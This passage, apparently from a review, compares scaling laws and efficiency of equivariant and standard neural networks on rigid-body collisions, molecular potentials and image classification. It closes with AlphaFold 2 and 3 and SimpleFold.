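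The crossing is not a usable prediction, because it lies eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run and, as Zhao and Ren point out, uncertainty about an exponent matters more the further a forecast goes. If the ratio at 10¹⁸ FLOPs is held fixed, changing the difference between the exponents from 0.032 to 0.042 or 0.022 moves the crossing to about 10²⁵ or 10³¹ FLOPs. The intervals also allow the equivariant model to have the better exponent, in which case it would never lose its lead. However, the fitted law underestimates the loss of the largest equivariant models, so it may overstate their performance at the top of the range. The data do support an advantage for the equivariant model of about a factor of two over a thousandfold range of compute.

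It is harder to tell how much of that factor comes from symmetry, because GATr differs from a standard transformer in more than its equivariance constraint. Its geometric product can express the free flight of a rigid body with very few channels, which Brehmer and colleagues suggest is one reason small versions of GATr do so well. A representation that suits mechanics might help even without an equivariance constraint. However, the experiment may also understate the benefit of symmetry. Gravity always points down in these scenes, so the standard transformer only has to handle horizontal shifts and rotations about the vertical, which is less symmetry than the full group built into GATr.

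### From nominal FLOPs to running time

Brehmer and colleagues estimated compute as a constant times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant is 6 for the standard transformer and about 61 for GATr, which uses each weight many times.

This formula counts only the linear layers. It assumes that the sequence is short relative to the model, which was often not true here. In a standard transformer with four blocks and a width of 128, a configuration in the study's family, the linear layers do about 0.6 million multiplications per token. Attention over 5,470 tokens adds at least ten times as many. The formula therefore leaves out most of the arithmetic in small models of both kinds, and it is unclear which kind this favours. The omission matters less in larger models because the arithmetic in the linear layers grows faster with model size than the arithmetic in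 attention.

Running time differed even more. Nominal FLOPs processed per second varied by a factor of about 100 across the runs. Small models and equivariant models used the GPU least efficiently, because GATr's code consists of many small operations and often had to wait for the CPU. Two models with the same nominal FLOPs could differ tenfold in training time. If the equivariant model were ten times slower, its twelvefold advantage at 10¹⁸ FLOPs would shrink to a factor of 1.2, and at 10¹⁹ the standard transformer would be slightly ahead.

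So the experiment does not show that GATr was more efficient to train. Brehmer and colleagues accept this, but argue that nominal FLOPs are still the best guide to what well-optimised code could achieve. They had not tuned the batch size for speed, and better code seems possible for other equivariant designs. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan et al., 2026) reports that faster implementations made it much more efficient to train two equivariant interatomic potentials, NequIP and Allegro, on very large datasets.

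### A growing advantage on molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured both FLOPs and hours. They trained interatomic potentials on 34 million electrically neutral molecules from OMol25, about 920 million atoms in total, using each molecule once per model. Every network in the main comparison passes messages between neighbouring atoms, and none is a transformer.

The unconstrained network feeds the relative positions of two atoms directly into ordinary layers. EGNN's messages depend only on lengths, which rotation doesn't change, and these messages update a set of vectors on each atom. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, including the angle between the two planes defined by four atoms. eSEN stores irreps, here up to degree 4, and combines them using the rotation method of Passaro and Zitnick.

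Besides symmetry, the networks therefore differ in body order (the number of atoms whose states determine one message) and tensor order (the highest degree of the geometric features). In the fits below, C is in PFLOPs (10¹⁵ operations) and H is in GPU-hours.

| Network | Rotation symmetry built in | Body order | Tensor order | Largest model (parameters) | Loss by compute | Loss by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
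| Unconstrained | No | 2 | – | 79 million | 0.93 / C^0.14 | 0.75 / H^0.21 |
| EGNN | Yes | 2 | 1 | 63 million | 0.78 / C^0.17 | 0.69 / H^0.27 |
| GemNet-OC | Yes | 4 | 0 | 8.3 million | 0.49 / C^0.25 | 0.36 / H^0.33 |
| eSEN | Yes | 2 | 4 | 3.7 million | 0.70 / C^0.40 | 0.36 / H^0.45 |

Differences in exponent of this size open up a wide gap within the range of the experiment. The following losses come from the fits with a third decimal place in the coefficients:

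| Compute (PFLOPs) | Unconstrained loss | EGNN loss | eSEN loss | Unconstrained ÷ EGNN | Unconstrained ÷ eSEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.043 | 1.5 | 8.0 |

The largest unconstrained and eSEN models used roughly 500 and 800 PFLOPs, so the last row is a slight extrapolation. The hardware objection doesn't explain the gap, which remains when compute is measured in GPU time instead of FLOPs. All the networks ran on the same type of GPU, and the unconstrained network's loss is about 2 times eSEN's after one GPU-hour and 6 times after 100.

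The exponents look well separated. Using a different fitting method, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh got intervals of 0.142 to 0.159 for the unconstrained network and 0.342 to 0.451 for eSEN. These intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the data points are checkpoints from the same training runs and so aren't independent, but they would have to be much wider to overlap. In a smaller experiment on four million structures of more varied kinds, including metal complexes and biomolecules, the exponents still differed greatly.

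Most of the improvement in scaling exponents comes from networks that can represent more geometric detail, rather than from adding rotation symmetry. Going from no rotation symmetry to EGNN raises the exponent only from 0.14 to 0.17. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation fully, apart from numerical error, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. That range is hard to attribute to the "degree" of equivariance, which Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude improves exponents.

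The exponent also varies within a single architecture. Raising eSEN's maximum degree from 2 to 4 improved the exponent from 0.35 to 0.40, though both versions have the same symmetry. It also raised the prefactor from 0.51 to 0.70, so by these rounded fits the degree-2 version has the lower loss up to about 560 PFLOPs, near the top of the tested range. GemNet-OC likewise has a lower loss than eSEN below about 12 PFLOPs.

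An advocate of equivariance could reply that high-degree irreps exist only because of the symmetry, so the extra detail is a benefit of building the symmetry in. That is a fair defence of eSEN, but it gives weaker support to the general claim that symmetry improves scaling exponents, since EGNN also has the symmetry and gains little.

### Whether training can supply the same gain

Brehmer and colleagues tested data augmentation by fixing the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varying the number of distinct training examples, from 200 billion tokens seen once to about two million tokens seen repeatedly. Without augmentation, the plain transformer fell far behind as the data shrank. With random shifts and rotations on every pass, it did as well as GATr in the small-data regime, where training took thousands of passes.

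At the other extreme, where every example is new, augmentation made no difference because a rotated example is just one more new example. GATr kept its factor-of-two advantage. In this study, then, augmentation made up for the non-equivariant model's lower data efficiency but not for its lower efficiency in nominal compute.

On molecules, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of the dataset for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its loss stopped following the power law. With augmentation, its loss followed 0.96 / C^0.14, almost the same as with fresh data. eSEN's loss in the same setting followed 0.73 / C^0.38, so the gap between the two models kept growing with compute.

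The two results are compatible. A hundred passes over 1% of the data involve as many examples as one pass over all of it, and both networks scaled nearly as if those examples had been new, so the amount of data was not yet limiting performance. Data did limit performance in the small-data runs on colliding objects, and once a model has learned all it can from its data, using compute more efficiently can't lower the loss.

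A symmetry loss did not help either. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added the unconstrained network's error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to its training loss. The exponent for data rose from 0.31 to 0.40, but the exponent for model size fell from 0.28 to 0.25, and the exponent for compute barely changed, from 0.142 to 0.147. The prefactor worsened from 0.93 to 1.18, about as much as the extra compute alone would cause. Processing six molecules instead of one multiplies the compute by 6, which would multiply the prefactor by 6^0.142, or 1.29, and raise it to 1.20.

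This symmetry loss amounts to augmentation with several copies at once. The penalty in TransIP instead acts on the network's internal embedding. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say that other symmetry losses might scale differently.

They also averaged the trained network's predictions over random rotations. The improvement was small at every model size, stopped growing by about 32 rotations, and left the exponent for model size unchanged. Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem about averaging applies only loosely here, because the loss isn't a pure squared error. Still, if averaging removes little of the error, most of the unconstrained network's error came from predicting roughly the same wrong forces in every orientation, and eSEN's large lead must come mainly from fitting the forces better.

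### How to divide a compute budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a team can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. This choice affects any comparison between two architectures, because the balance of model size and training time that suits one can handicap the other.

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Both studies fitted the law

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

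and minimised it with the product of N and D held in proportion to the budget. The best model size then grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens as C^(1 − a). If the loss falls slowly as models grow (a small α), more of any extra compute should go into model size.

Brehmer and colleagues found that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power a, with a = 0.29 for the standard transformer and 0.68 for GATr. With ten times the compute, the standard model should therefore double in size and train on five times as many tokens, while GATr should become almost five times larger and train on twice as many. According to the fits, the best standard model at 10¹⁸ FLOPs has about a million parameters and the best GATr about 90,000, and both train on similar numbers of tokens. The best standard model is about 60 times larger than the best GATr at 10¹⁶ FLOPs but only four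 or five times larger at 10¹⁹.

They offer three possible explanations. First, the standard transformer may start from better initial weights and so need fewer steps. Second, the two families have different ratios of width to depth. Third, GATr can represent free motion with very few parameters, but collisions need more non-geometric channels, so further progress requires a model closer in size to the standard one.

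Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found more uniform results for the molecular networks. All four had values of a between 0.48 and 0.53, so with ten times the compute, both the model and the training set should be about three times larger. This matches the usual advice for language models. It may not hold generally, even for molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that UMA's developers, who built this family of potentials on eSEN, found that model size should grow faster than data when training on a mixture of molecules and materials.

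Comparing models with equal parameter counts isn't a fair test of efficiency. At the same size and training length, GATr uses ten times as many nominal FLOPs as a standard transformer, and eSEN uses about 32 times as many as the unconstrained network. These differences support Joshi's preference for comparing models by FLOPs or running time.

### Why one advantage stays constant and the other grows

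Part of the contrast comes from the choice of networks. Brehmer and colleagues picked GATr because it resembles a standard transformer, and gave both models the same attention pattern and treatment of rigid objects. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared networks already in use for molecules, which differ in almost every respect. GemNet-OC receives messages from up to 50 neighbours within 10 ångströms, while the others receive them from up to 30 within 6. The unconstrained network got worse with more layers, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh kept it at five, while EGNN and eSEN had twelve. The extra depth is a real benefit of symmetry if symmetry is what makes deep message passing work, but if another unconstrained design could use that depth, the comparison overstates the benefit.

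Among the models tested on molecules, the unconstrained network and EGNN are the closest pair. Their loss ratio rises only from 1.2 to 1.5 over a thousandfold increase in compute, much more like the result on colliding objects. The ratio grows far more when body order or tensor order also differs between the models.

The tasks also differ. If the explanation about collisions is right, the error that remains at large budgets comes from detecting contacts, where GATr has no special advantage, so there is no reason to expect its lead to grow. A molecule's energy, however, depends smoothly on distances and angles, so finer angular features can keep reducing the error. *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, a 2025 study of learned dynamical systems, provides some independent evidence that the task shapes the curve, since different architectures often have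 similar curves on the same dataset.

The exponents are not directly comparable because Brehmer and colleagues used a squared error, while the formula in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averages unsquared errors in energy and force. Squaring an error that falls as a power law doubles its exponent. In unsquared terms, the two exponents for colliding objects would be about 0.13 and 0.12, near the unconstrained network's 0.14. This widens the gap with eSEN's 0.40.

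Neither study comes close to industrial scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh widened each network until it filled the memory of one 40-gigabyte GPU, which limited eSEN to 3.7 million parameters. They also left out denoising pretraining, in which a network first learns to return randomly displaced atoms to their original positions. The developers of Orb, a non-equivariant potential, rely on this step, so the comparison lacked the best training method for unconstrained models. Small model size is less of a concern here than in language modelling, because machine-learned interatomic potentials are typically orders of magnitude smaller than even moderate language models, as Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) note in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*. They still treat the choice between built-in structure and scale as unsettled.

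The scaling comparison lacks a transformer, which is its largest gap for assessing the proposal to combine symmetry with transformers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a plain transformer with raw atomic coordinates as inputs, but its loss stopped improving almost immediately. Elhag and colleagues trained plain transformers on the same family of data with some success, so the failure was probably due to the training recipe rather than a limit of the architecture.

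In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025) compared a plain transformer with EquiformerV2 on crystals from OMat24, a dataset of inorganic materials. EquiformerV2's loss fell with dataset size D as D^−0.242, and the transformer's only as D^−0.052. However, many of the transformers had converged to predicting zero force for every atom. They began to learn only above about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and their best loss was about 25, against 3 for EquiformerV2. Trikha and colleagues say they had too few results to fit a compute scaling law for the transformer, and they leave data augmentation to future work. The study is good evidence that a plain transformer without data augmentation starts slowly on small datasets, but it can't show what happens once the transformer begins to learn.

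A cleaner experiment would change one property at a time. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, a 2026 study of turbulence models, does this by comparing equivariant and non-equivariant networks, each with and without access to neighbouring points, over a range of sizes. A similar experiment for molecules would hold body order, depth and neighbourhood fixed, and match the networks by training time instead of parameter count. Local canonicalisation would make this easier, because the equivariant and augmented versions can share the same layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh list canonicalisation and frame averaging among the methods whose scaling laws they plan to study.

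## Trials on images

Photographs are a harder test for equivariant transformers than collisions or molecules, whose symmetries are exact. The symmetries of photographs are only approximate, and images are where plain transformers became known for no longer needing built-in structure at scale. The best results so far have been more in reducing the compute needed to run a network than in improving its accuracy.

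### How vision became the standard counterexample

The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues outperformed convolutional networks only when trained on far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and larger versions needed more data than smaller ones. With ImageNet alone, the "Large" model (307 million parameters) did worse than the "Base" model (86 million). The two were about level with 14 million images, and the larger models showed their full advantage only with 303 million images.

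In a controlled comparison, the transformers needed two to four times less compute than convolutional networks to reach the same performance. Hybrids, which take their tokens from a convolutional network's feature maps instead of from raw patches, did slightly better than the plain transformers with little compute, but the difference vanished in larger models. This fits Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge gives an early advantage that disappears with scale.

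*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) disputes what it calls the "widely held view" that vision transformers do better at scale because they have fewer inductive biases. Its convolutional network, ConvNeXt, matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size after pre-training on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images. However, Swin also has some of convolution's locality bias, because it restricts attention to local windows.

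*CoAtNet* (2021) uses convolution in the early layers and attention in the later ones. The best version not pre-trained on Google's in-house images reached 88.56% accuracy on ImageNet. The largest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which was 2.3 times larger and had trained on 23 times as many images, scored 88.55%. A larger CoAtNet pre-trained on the in-house images reached 89.77%.

In the largest-scale reply, *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using from 400 to 110,000 TPU core-hours. The loss followed a power law in compute. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the networks matched published results for vision transformers trained with similar compute, and the best one reached 90.4% accuracy. The transformer results came from other papers with different training recipes, so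 the comparison could hide a modest gap in either direction.

Sources also disagree about computational efficiency. *Dive into Deep Learning* says that convolutional networks can adopt the improvements of vision transformers only by using more computation, and that recent Nvidia chips have widened the gap. In its developers' tests, however, ConvNeXt ran slightly faster than Swin.

In the later results, convolution does not seem to limit a network even with billions of images, so vision is a weak argument against built-in symmetry. The results don't establish a lasting benefit either, and they concern locality and shifts rather than rotations and reflections.

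### Mirror symmetry as a way to save arithmetic

The usual case for equivariance is that it saves data, which matters less when images are plentiful. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) argue instead that it can save compute. If networks learn the symmetry from data anyway, designers may as well build it in and use it to reduce the compute the layers need.

The only symmetry built into these networks is left-right mirroring. Half of the features in each token stay the same when the image is mirrored, and the other half change sign. An equivariant linear layer can't mix the two halves, so two half-width matrices replace one full matrix. At a width of 1,280, this reduces the multiplications per token from 1,638,400 (1,280²) to 819,200 (2 × 640²).

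The trials used ImageNet and ViT-H, the "Huge" vision transformer, which has 632 million parameters. The hybrid in the table uses ordinary layers later in the network.

| ViT-H version | GFLOPs per image | Images per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 168.0 | 431 | 84.6% |
| Mirror symmetry, hybrid | 127.6 | 466 | 85.0% |
| Mirror symmetry throughout | 87.3 | 501 | 84.4% |

Building mirror symmetry into the whole model cut the arithmetic by 48% but raised the speed by only 16%. The method worked better in large models. Smaller ones lost accuracy, and the smallest, ViT-S, failed to converge. Bökman and colleagues trained each equivariant model once and took the baseline scores from earlier work, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

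### Quick ViTs

In a paper earlier titled *Octic Vision Transformers*, Nordström and colleagues extended the method to all eight symmetries of the square, which reduces the FLOPs in linear layers by a factor of 5.33. Their main models are equivariant only in the first half of their blocks. In the hybrid version, ordinary blocks then process the features with no symmetry constraint.

The invariant version converts the features at the midpoint into numbers that don't change when the image is mirrored or turned by 90 degrees, so the final classification doesn't change either. It keeps the invariant irrep and replaces the others with their absolute values or lengths.

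Nordström and colleagues trained these models on ImageNet for 400 passes using DeiT III, an established recipe for supervised training. The speeds below and those in the previous table come from different set-ups.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs per image | Images per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H, standard | 632.1 | 167.8 | 569 | 84.6% |
| ViT-H, mirror hybrid | 474.2 | 127.4 | 640 | 85.0% |
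| ViT-H, eight-symmetry hybrid | 355.8 | 102.3 | 660 | 85.0% |
| ViT-H, eight-symmetry invariant | 362.3 | 104.0 | 657 | 84.7% |
| ViT-L, standard | 304.4 | 61.9 | 1,421 | 84.2% |
| ViT-L, mirror hybrid | 228.3 | 46.9 | 1,610 | 84.5% |
| ViT-L, eight-symmetry hybrid | 171.3 | 37.7 | 1,615 | 84.5% |
| ViT-L, eight-symmetry invariant | 175.5 | 38.5 | 1,618 | 84.0% |

The ViT-H hybrid uses 39% fewer FLOPs than the standard model without losing accuracy, but it processes only 16% more images per second. Mirror symmetry alone provides most of that speed-up. Going from two symmetries to eight removes another fifth of the FLOPs but makes ViT-H only 3% faster and ViT-L barely faster. Training speeds up by a similar amount, 16% for the ViT-H hybrid with this recipe.

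The accuracy gains are too small to be strong evidence. With 50,000 validation images, each score has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, not counting any variation between training runs. The baseline scores again come from earlier papers. However, Nordström and colleagues kept the training settings designed for standard transformers, which may have lowered their own models' scores.

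They did train their own baselines in a second experiment, which used DINOv2, a method that learns visual features without labels. They froze each trained network and fitted a linear layer on top, either to classify whole images or to label the regions within them. The score for region labeling is the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Model | GFLOPs per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K regions | VOC2012 regions |
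|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H, standard | 127.7 | 81.7% | 34.7 | 70.7 |
| ViT-H, hybrid | 77.5 | 82.2% | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| ViT-H, invariant | 77.7 | 81.9% | 33.9 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L, standard | 61.9 | 80.9% | 33.2 | 69.1 |
| ViT-L, hybrid | 37.7 | 81.3% | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| ViT-L, invariant | 38.5 | 81.2% | 32.6 | 70.0 |

The hybrid matches or beats the standard model in every column. This comparison is better evidence than the supervised result, because one team trained both models the same way. The invariant version does well at classification but falls behind on ADE20K at both sizes. Perhaps it discards orientation too early, as in Cohen and Welling's example of the face.

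Invariance suits some kinds of images better than it suits photographs. White blood cells, for example, have no right way up. After fine-tuning on about 354,000 images of blood and bone marrow, the invariant ViT-L beat the standard ViT-L on most measures.

### Speed-ups for larger models

Wider layers turn more of the saved arithmetic into speed, so Nordström and colleagues also timed equivariant versions of architectures up to ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Every block was equivariant in this test.

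| Architecture | Width | Reduction in FLOPs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 1,024 | 4.58× | 1.32× |
| ViT-H | 1,280 | 4.58× | 1.47× |
| ViT-G | 1,664 | 4.88× | 1.91× |
| ViT-e | 1,792 | 5.01× | 2.37× |
| ViT-22B | 6,144 | 5.18× | 3.54× |

The successful designs would gain less speed than these figures suggest, because they constrain only half of their blocks. If half of the running time shrinks by a factor of 3.54 and the rest stays the same, the whole network runs 1/(0.5 + 0.5/3.54) = 1.56 times as fast. The same formula gives 1.19 for ViT-H and 1.14 for ViT-L, close to the measured 1.16 and 1.14. A half-equivariant network can't reach twice the speed of a standard one, however wide its layers are.

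Making every block equivariant would remove that limit, but it lowered accuracy in the only case with a reported figure. A fully equivariant ViT-L scored 79.5%, compared with 84.2% for the standard model. Even the half-equivariant ViT-B, the next size down, reached 83.0%. The fully equivariant network's linear layers have only an eighth of the usual weights, so it may have been too small. A wider one might recover the accuracy, but the savings would be smaller.

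### Symmetry or block structure?

Unlike a standard transformer, a Quick ViT has linear layers made of separate blocks, which saves arithmetic, and these blocks match how real images rotate and reflect. One experiment partly separates the effect of using blocks from the effect of matching them to these symmetries.

Nordström and colleagues removed the equivariance constraint from the hybrid ViT-B's patch embedding, the layer that turns image patches into tokens. The later layers kept their block structure, but the features no longer had to change in the prescribed way when the image was rotated. Training could still have produced an equivariant embedding. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.4%.

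The saving in arithmetic therefore comes from the blocks, with or without the symmetry. Symmetry adds 0.6 percentage points of accuracy for the same amount of computation. That estimate comes from a single comparison at one model size. The comparison may also have been unfair to the unconstrained version, because its position vectors and nonlinear functions still followed the pattern of the symmetry group, which may not suit arbitrary features.

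A stronger baseline would be a network whose block structure was chosen only for speed. In a 16-bit timing test at widths of 1,024 and 4,096, a layer of eight equal blocks ran 3.6 times as fast as a standard layer, while the equivariant layer ran 2.6 times as fast. Nordström and colleagues did not train such a network. It would need a way to exchange information between blocks, which Quick ViTs do with the Fourier transforms around each nonlinear function. If it matched a Quick ViT's accuracy, symmetry would not be needed for efficiency, although symmetry would still guarantee consistency.

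### Designs from 2026 on small datasets

Quick ViTs keep the number of features fixed and reduce computation. Another approach keeps the number of parameters fixed and reuses each weight for every transformation in the group, which increases computation. *REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) does this with an attention layer that computes its queries, keys and values by convolution. Convolution already supplies positional information, so the network needs no position vectors.

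With about 44,000 parameters, the network needs 29 million multiplications and additions without rotation symmetry, 116 million with four rotations and 233 million with eight. The following comparisons hold the number of parameters fixed, and the baseline is the same design with only shift symmetry.

| Dataset | Images | Added symmetries | Baseline accuracy | Equivariant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
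| Rotated handwritten digits | 62,000 | Eight rotations | 95.97% | 98.03% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 60,000 | Quarter turns and reflections | 89.2% | 92.68% |
| PatchCamelyon breast tissue | 327,000 | Quarter turns and reflections | 86.4% | 90.75% |

The gains are large, but the equivariant models also did several times as much arithmetic. On the rotated digits, Zaheer and colleagues trained a plain vision transformer with rotated and shifted copies of the images, and it scored 91.67%. The shift-only baseline closes about two thirds of the gap between that model and the equivariant one, so rotation symmetry accounts for less of the improvement than other parts of the design do.

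Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, varied the amount of data. Their construction covers any finite group of planar rotations and reflections, including the twelve symmetries of a hexagon for images cut into hexagonal patches. They tested it on PatternNet, which has 30,400 aerial images in 38 classes, using models with at most half a million parameters.

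When trained on a tenth of the images (about 2,400), the equivariant models clearly beat the ordinary transformer at equal parameter counts. When trained on all 24,320, the models were "practically indistinguishable", and one with reflection symmetry seemed slightly worse than the ordinary transformer. Aerial images have no natural upright orientation, so a broken symmetry is unlikely to explain this. The gap also shrank as data grew in the regression example. Ông and Bökman say it is unclear whether their results hold at scale.

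With a tenth of the data, a model with six of the hexagon's twelve symmetries slightly outperformed one with all twelve. Ông and Bökman conjecture that invariant classifiers mostly use the features that no transformation changes. These make up a twelfth of the features for the full hexagon group and a sixth for the smaller group.

An ablation of Quick ViTs is consistent with this conjecture. The fully equivariant ViT-L scored 79.2% when its classifier could use only the invariant eighth of the features, and 79.5% with the best methods that used all the features. This is weak support, because a network whose classifier can use only the invariant features during training will learn to put the useful information in them.

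### Designs from 2026 on ImageNet

*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) converts existing architectures, including Swin, by making each component equivariant. For example, patches that a quarter turn moves into each other's places, such as those in the four corners of the image, share one position vector. Zaheer and colleagues scaled REViT up to ImageNet by restricting attention to local windows and reducing the resolution in stages. A follow-up paper, *REViT-v2* (Zaheer, Moon and Park, 2026), describes this version in more detail and adds two other model sizes.

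Both teams report gains over a standard ViT-S, but their baselines are very different. DeiT-S in the table is the ViT-S architecture trained with a recipe designed for ImageNet.

| Model | Built-in symmetry | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained by Zaheer and colleagues | None | 22 | 72.08% |
| ViT-S, trained by Fu and colleagues | None | 22 | 78.23% |
| DeiT-S | None | 22 | 79.90% |
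| ViT-S, converted by Fu and colleagues | Reflections | 17 | 78.69% |
| REViT | Quarter turns and reflections | 18 | 79.27% |
| REViT-v2, largest | Quarter turns and reflections | 47 | 80.9% |
| Swin-T, trained by Fu and colleagues | None | 28 | 80.99% |
| Swin-T, converted by Fu and colleagues | Quarter turns | 28 | 82.07% |

The scores of the three standard models with 22 million parameters differ by almost eight percentage points, more than any gain from symmetry in the table. REViT beats its own baseline by seven points but trails DeiT-S, and the largest REViT-v2 does no better than an ordinary Swin-T with 28 million parameters. An equivariant ResNet scored 77.37% with 11 million parameters, so REViT looks like an improvement on earlier equivariant networks.

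Fu and colleagues' largest gain was also measured against a weak baseline. Their equivariant ViT-B scored 80.28% and their standard ViT-B 77.18%, but the standard model did worse than their own smaller ViT-S, and the well-trained DeiT-B reaches 81.8%. The equivariant model also had fewer than half as many parameters (38 million instead of 87 million), which could have reduced overfitting regardless of symmetry.

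Fu and colleagues' Swin results are more persuasive because the baseline is respectable and building in quarter-turn symmetry leaves the parameter count unchanged. With reflection symmetry, the gain was only 0.11 points. Equivariant Swin-T also improved object detection on COCO, which has 118,000 training images, raising the standard score for locating objects from 43.7 to 45.4. In a network that sharpens low-resolution images, an equivariant Swin design roughly matched the original with 5.2 million parameters instead of 11.8 million. They report parameter counts for these comparisons, but not FLOPs or running times.

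Zaheer and colleagues acknowledge that REViT is slower than standard models of similar size. On rotated digits, REViT-v2 matched the accuracy of attention over the whole image while cutting FLOPs from 1.69 billion to 80 million, but latency fell only to 61% of the original. Lowering the resolution early in the network was enough by itself to cut FLOPs to 334 million and latency to 75%, so the local attention windows account for only part of the reduction.

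### What a decisive trial would need

None of these equivariant transformers was trained for classification on more than ImageNet's 1.3 million images, whereas the plain vision transformer's advantage appeared only with 14 million or more. The largest public collections contain up to five billion. Quick ViTs trained for 400 passes over the same photographs, where a constraint can help by limiting overfitting. Web-scale training would show whether the compute savings persist when most images are new. It would also give an unconstrained network more chance to use the fact that photographs are usually upright.

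Nobody has trained a Quick ViT larger than ViT-H. Wider models do better in the layer timings, but their accuracy is unknown. It is also unknown what share of the blocks can be equivariant before accuracy suffers.

The comparison also needs tuned baselines with equal running time. The ViT-H hybrid trains 16% faster under the supervised recipe, so in the time it takes for 400 passes over ImageNet, the standard model could make about 464. That extra training might be enough to erase the hybrid's 0.4-point lead. The fairest design would tune both architectures separately and fit their losses against GPU-hours, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did for molecules, and include a block-structured network without symmetry as a third model.

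## The record of molecular and protein models

AlphaFold 3 no longer has built-in rotation symmetry, but most of the best interatomic potentials still do. Both sides of the debate cite these systems, but the evidence is observational. The builders chose the architectures, and between releases they also changed the data, training recipe, model size and often the task, while most failed attempts went unpublished.

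AlphaFold 3 predicts structures accurately without an equivariant network, so accurate prediction doesn't require one. But its developers did not report an equivariant version trained on the same data, so we can't tell whether dropping equivariance made it more accurate.

### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids and from related sequences. A large network, the trunk, computes how the parts of the chain relate to each other, and a smaller structure module then places the amino acids in space. Each amino acid i has a reference frame Tᵢ, a rotation and a translation that convert its local coordinates into global ones.

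The structure module uses invariant point attention. Besides ordinary queries and keys, each amino acid produces a few query points q and key points k in its own frame. The attention score decreases with the squared distance between these points in global coordinates:

|Tᵢq − Tⱼk|²

Applying a rotation and translation G to the whole protein replaces each frame Tᵢ with GTᵢ. Since G preserves distances, |GTᵢq − GTⱼk|² doesn't change. The module also averages value points in global coordinates and converts the result back into the frame of amino acid i. G cancels in this step because (GTᵢ)⁻¹GTⱼ = Tᵢ⁻¹Tⱼ. The module then predicts a small movement of each frame in that frame's own coordinates, so the final structure rotates and translates with the starting frames.

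Jumper and colleagues found that removing invariant point attention alone reduced accuracy only slightly. Removing it together with recycling, in which the network receives its own prediction as a new input, reduced accuracy much more. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) cites the ablations as evidence that equivariance contributes little to AlphaFold 2's performance. The task may be part of the reason, since a sequence has no orientation and the trunk can do most of the processing before there is a structure to rotate.

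AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues published in 2024, replaced the structure module with a diffusion model. It starts with random positions for all the atoms, and a transformer removes the noise in many steps, guided by the trunk's output. This transformer works on raw coordinates and has no built-in rotation or translation symmetry. During training, the developers ran the trunk once per example and trained the diffusion model on 48 copies of the true structure, each with its own random rotation, translation and noise. Because the trunk's output doesn't depend on the pose, this augmentation needed no extra passes through the trunk, which uses the most compute.

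The developers mainly wanted generality and simplicity. AlphaFold 2 describes a protein by frames and torsion angles, which are awkward for drugs, ions and nucleic acids, whereas a list of atom positions works for any molecule. They had also seen that simplifying AlphaFold 2's structure module had only a modest effect on accuracy. Learning to remove small amounts of noise teaches the network local chemistry, so they no longer needed AlphaFold 2's hand-tuned penalties for impossible bonds. They left out equivariance because the diffusion model didn't require it.

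They still made some use of the symmetry. Before computing the main diffusion loss, they rotated and shifted the true structure to fit the network's output as closely as possible, so the loss did not penalize a wrong overall orientation.

### Structure generation after AlphaFold 3

In 2023, Yuyang Wang and colleagues at Apple took the simplification further with Molecular Conformer Fields, a method for generating conformers, the three-dimensional shapes that a small molecule can take. It treats a conformer as a function that maps each atom in the molecule's bond diagram to a point in space, and trains a diffusion model to generate such functions. The network does not enforce rotation symmetry. It gave better results on drug-like molecules than an earlier method that combined torsion angles with an equivariant network, but it was also much larger.

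SimpleFold (2025), from the same group, applies this approach to proteins. It uses standard transformer blocks and randomly rotated training structures, without AlphaFold's layers for pairs of amino acids. Its largest version, with three billion parameters, performs close to the leading systems. However, most of its roughly nine million training structures are predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both use invariant point attention. SimpleFold therefore shows that a plain transformer can learn from the predictions of models with built-in symmetry, but not that it could have learned the same things from experimental structures alone.

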